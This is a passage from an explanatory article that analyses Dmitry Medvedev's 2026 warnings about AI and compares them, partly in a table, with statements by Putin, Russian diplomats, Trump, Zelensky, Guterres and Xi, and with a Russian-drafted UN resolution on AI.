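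However, the September post is hard to read as a show of loyalty to Putin. It contains no praise of him, no Russian achievement and no plan, and it ends with humanity hoping for mercy from a machine. Medvedev's earlier statements fit that reading better, since he urged Russia to stay in the AI race in February and attacked Western companies in August.

### More than one motive

The three readings are compatible, because sincere concern is about what Medvedev believes, propaganda about whose interests a statement serves, and signalling about whom he wants to reach. He may well think AI is dangerous, notice that blaming Western companies is well received in Moscow, and write knowing that Putin's staff will see it. This mix of motives would not be unusual for a politician, and his critics and ISW could both be partly right.

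The mix of sincerity, propaganda and signalling seems to vary from one statement to the next. The 2021 meeting looks most like ordinary official concern, along with some worry about Russia's image. The November attack on neocolonialists is close to plain propaganda. The September post is the hardest to classify, partly because Medvedev may simply have wanted an audience, on a widely discussed subject, and believed roughly half of what he wrote. He published it on his birthday, in the joking style that his followers expect and that he had used in slides for students the year before.

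## How do his warnings compare with those of other leaders?

Medvedev's warnings are less unusual than his reputation suggests. Like him, Volodymyr Zelensky has objected to machines that choose whom to kill, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has worried about attacks on critical infrastructure. A Russian diplomat has told the UN Security Council that an AI race could threaten humanity's existence. Unlike most of them, Medvedev recommends international rules and gives up on them in the same paragraph.

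Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Medvedev's AI warnings with those of other politicians. He has contrasted himself with the gloomier Elon Musk, and Russian news sites placed remarks by scientists and a company chief beneath his September post, but none of those people governs a country. The table compares him with national leaders and the head of the UN, using one major statement from each.

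| Speaker | Main harm | Who is blamed | Remedy | Is agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medvedev, September 2026 | Industrial accidents; extinction is "foggy" | Greedy corporations, human passions | Common principles among countries | No |
| Putin, November 2026 | Cyberattacks, military misuse, foreign values | Malicious users, makers of foreign models | Russian models, human control, few bans | Unclear; blocking AI is impossible |
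| Trump, September 2026 | None; an AI takeover is a "hoax" | People who want limits | None needed | Not wanted, though he later softened |
| Zelensky, September 2025 | Autonomous drones, an AI arms race | Russia | Global rules for AI weapons; stopping Russia | Yes, but he doubts that law alone protects anyone |
| Guterres, September 2025 | Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, faked media | No country by name | A ban on weapons without human control | Yes, if countries act soon |
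| Xi, November 2025 | Risks in general, unequal access | No country by name | A world AI organisation | Yes |

### Medvedev and Putin

In September 2017, Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. People usually quote this remark, his best-known on AI, as a statement of ambition. In the same talk, he also said that AI brought threats that were hard to predict and that nobody should have a monopoly on it. He promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead.

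By 2023 Putin was directing his complaint about monopoly at the West. That November, at AI Journey, an annual conference run by the bank Sber, he said the West must not be allowed to monopolise AI and promised a more ambitious Russian strategy, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023). He called Western models "xenophobic" and accused them of the "cancellation" of Russian culture, according to Meduza's *'Cancellation in the digital space'* (2023). Two years later, at the same event, he said language models could influence the views of entire nations and that Russia needed its own to preserve its sovereignty, as Bryanski reported for Reuters in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force* (2025).

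These are speeches at a trade show, and the setting probably affects their tone. The Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) describes Putin touring an exhibition of generative AI with Sber's chief executive before the main session. A president is unlikely to dwell on catastrophic risks from AI right after viewing his host's products.

Putin and Medvedev sounded quite different on AI in the summer of 2026. On 11 August Putin said he had never been afraid of threats from AI technology, RIA Novosti reported. On 28 August Medvedev spoke of AI that created hacking bots without instructions, and in September he called the fears real. Putin's next reported warning, on 5 October, was much milder. He said that people who used AI without thinking for themselves could get a bad result, according to RIA Novosti.

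Putin spoke more about danger on 26 November, again at AI Journey. RIA Novosti quoted him as saying that as systems became more autonomous and AI agents appeared (programs that carry out tasks on their own), AI could become an even more powerful tool for creating things or doing harm, including in war. According to Life.ru, he also warned that AI with unlimited access to information systems could greatly magnify the effects of human error and malice, and said that incidents involving AI had multiplied around the world. His digital development minister had recently called the previous month "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks on Russian systems. That surge may explain Putin's change in emphasis better than Medvedev's writing does.

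Putin describes AI as a tool "in human hands" that does damage when someone misuses it or makes a mistake, while Medvedev describes AI that can act on its own initiative or grow into a superintelligence. Putin therefore wants human control over what AI agents do, according to RBK, and protection for critical infrastructure, but he opposes "excessive prohibitions" because blocking the technology "just cannot be done". The last quotation comes from *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), a report by Sputnik, a state-owned agency that publishes for foreign readers.

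Most of Putin's speech was about using more AI, which he had urged before. He proposed updating the national strategy and ordered the development of large and small nuclear power plants to supply AI with electricity. Medvedev had used a nuclear plant as an example of what AI might destroy. The two ideas are compatible, since a reactor can power a data centre without AI running the reactor, but they give very different impressions of where AI is heading.

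Medvedev and Putin agree most about who is to blame. Putin said in November that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users, and that Russia must not end up in a position where someone abroad "presses a button" and everything stops. Ten days earlier, Medvedev had called AI a tool of "neocolonialists". Putin had been making a version of this argument since 2023, so Medvedev was following him on this point.

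### The position of Russian diplomats

The Foreign Ministry has sounded less alarmed than Medvedev about superintelligence. On 9 October 2026 its spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, responded to doomsday predictions by saying that nothing terrible or irreparable had happened. She said people were already learning to cope with problems such as deepfakes, and that the decay of society and of thinking was much more frightening. She blamed unnamed forces that wanted a society with only one permitted opinion, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. But RIA Novosti reported the same day that she had also warned that flirting with AI could completely destroy a person's individuality.

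Russia's diplomats have used stronger language at the UN. Dmitry Polyansky, then Russia's deputy ambassador there, made his statement about humanity's existence to the Security Council in September 2025, a year before Medvedev's post. At the Council's first debate on AI, in July 2023, he had questioned whether it should discuss the subject and said that experts in specialised forums might need years. His later warning shows that a Russian official could raise the possibility of extinction without departing from the official line. Outside diplomacy, Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, saw the approach of the apocalypse in the development of AI, according to an RBK headline published on the day of Putin's November speech.

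Medvedev's clearest break with the official line is over international agreement. Ten weeks after he wrote that countries would never agree on common principles, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian-drafted resolution on AI. The committee voted 79 to 57 on 24 November, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly is due to consider the text in December. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) quotes Dmitry Chumakov, another deputy ambassador, as saying its supporters wanted a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations".

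The resolution is mainly about access to AI, though, while Medvedev's post was about controlling it. According to SecurityLab's *Нейросети не должны быть привилегией избранных* (2026), the resolution recognises that open-source software, open models and open data can strengthen countries' digital sovereignty, and it encourages training programmes and wider access to computing power. It also supports two UN bodies that the Assembly created in August 2025, a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel has studied the loss of human control over autonomous systems, but the resolution would not limit what any company or army may build. It explicitly excludes military uses, as Sputnik's Chinese service reported.

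Medvedev has objected to autonomous weapons, which the text leaves out. His warning about biological weapons made with AI is in tension with the text, because a government worried about such weapons has some reason to be careful with open models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Russia's diplomats put access first, and in October a Foreign Ministry official said Russia was ready to share its AI capacity without political conditions, RIA Novosti reported.

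Medvedev blamed corporations for the failure to reach agreement, but in the New York vote the objections came from governments. SecurityLab reports that American diplomats argued that the text favoured particular technologies and put self-reliance above a wide choice of suppliers. Britain said countries should choose their own approach, and both countries opposed writing results of the first Global Dialogue into the resolution. The European Union, Japan and others feared that it would reopen or duplicate existing UN work. Corporate interests may lie behind some of these positions. But the Assembly had set up the panel and the dialogue unanimously, and 163 countries sent representatives to the first dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Governments can evidently agree to study and discuss AI, but that is far from agreeing to restrain it.

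Russia has itself resisted limits on military AI. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 countries supported. Medvedev does not mention the vote in his September post.

Medvedev mostly follows the official line on Western dominance, human control and the need to keep up, but departs from it by treating the fears about AI as justified and calling agreement hopeless. This does not amount to opposition, since he has not criticised Putin's plans or asked Russia to slow down.

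### Donald Trump

Trump and Medvedev both wrote about the end of the world on 14 September 2026. Trump dismissed "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" as "a HOAX" and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he also said he was a sufficient guardrail himself. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP story, reported that he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and likened fears about AI to warnings about climate change.

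The shared date looks like a coincidence. Russian outlets were reporting Medvedev's post by 08:15 in Moscow (01:15 in Washington), and AFP's story about Trump appeared more than sixteen hours later. So Medvedev was very unlikely to be answering Trump, and there is no sign that Trump had seen the post.

In their posts, both Trump and Medvedev doubt that AI will wipe out humanity, Trump flatly and Medvedev offhandedly. Trump suspects that people who want limits on AI are being dishonest about the danger, while Medvedev suspects the developers. Trump also treats his doubt about extinction as a reason to reject guardrails in general, which Medvedev does not do. Medvedev has the better argument on this point, because an AI system could make two aircraft collide without taking over the world.

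Trump's position soon shifted. By 24 September he was saying that regulating AI would be a key topic in his talks with Xi Jinping, according to a headline in Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". In February Medvedev had made the same point about falling behind, although Russia was already behind.

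### Zelensky, Guterres and Xi

Zelensky's speech to the General Assembly on 24 September 2025 comes closest to Medvedev's March 2026 article. Zelensky said the world was in the most destructive arms race in history because this one included AI, and predicted that drones would attack infrastructure and people on their own, without human involvement. He wanted global rules for AI in weapons and considered them as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear arms.

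Medvedev and Zelensky are on opposite sides of the war in which many of these weapons are being developed, and they blame different people. Zelensky held Russia responsible and argued that stopping it now would be cheaper than defending against what came next, while Medvedev wrote about combat drones in general terms. Zelensky shares some of Medvedev's doubt about international rules, telling the Assembly that weapons decide who survives and that international law does little for a country without powerful friends. He concluded that Ukraine needed both rules and weapons, and he did not tell his audience to hope for mercy.

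Guterres told the Security Council on the same day that AI-enabled cyberattacks could disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure within minutes, and he repeated his call for a ban on weapons that kill without human control. He also said that countries had managed dangerous technologies before by agreeing on rules, as with nuclear arms control and aviation safety. A year later, Medvedev used a nuclear plant and colliding aircraft to illustrate disaster. The nuclear and aviation industries have both had terrible accidents, but they also have international safety standards that countries negotiated despite commercial interests and the Cold War. That history is a good reason to doubt Medvedev's claim that greed makes agreement impossible.

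Of the three, Xi is the most reserved about specific harms. He told China's Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and in November 2025 he used a summit of Pacific countries to promote a World AI Cooperation Organisation. His prime minister, Li Qiang, warned in July 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Russian diplomats say something similar, and China supported Russia's resolution in November 2026. China presents agreement as achievable and offers to host it. Xi also made one narrow commitment with a rival in November 2024, when he and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

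### How much the speaker's power matters

Similar words have different consequences depending on who can act on them. Trump decided that he preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and signed an order adopting the new name within weeks. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Alimov, then complained that the name departed from the principle of human control and served American dominance. Vesti also quoted him on Russia's alternative, which is based on the equality of states, non-interference and developers' compliance with national laws. It is hard to see how a name weakens human control, but Moscow responded to it, while no government is known to have responded to Medvedev's post.

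A speaker's rank is a poor guide to whether a warning commits a government. Polyansky was much junior to Medvedev, but a diplomat who addresses the Security Council speaks for his government, and other countries can quote the statement back to it. Medvedev was writing on his own channel, so his warning did not commit Russia. Guterres cannot commit any country either, but he can put a proposal before all of them.

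A president's words matter more than Medvedev's because officials may have to carry them out and other governments plan around them. That doesn't make them more reliable. Trump went from "hoax" to accepting guardrails in under two months, and Putin's support for human control is little evidence of how Russian weapons work. But if Putin declared that countries could never agree on AI, other governments would have reason to conclude that Russia would not negotiate. When Medvedev wrote it, Russian diplomats went on gathering votes for their resolution.
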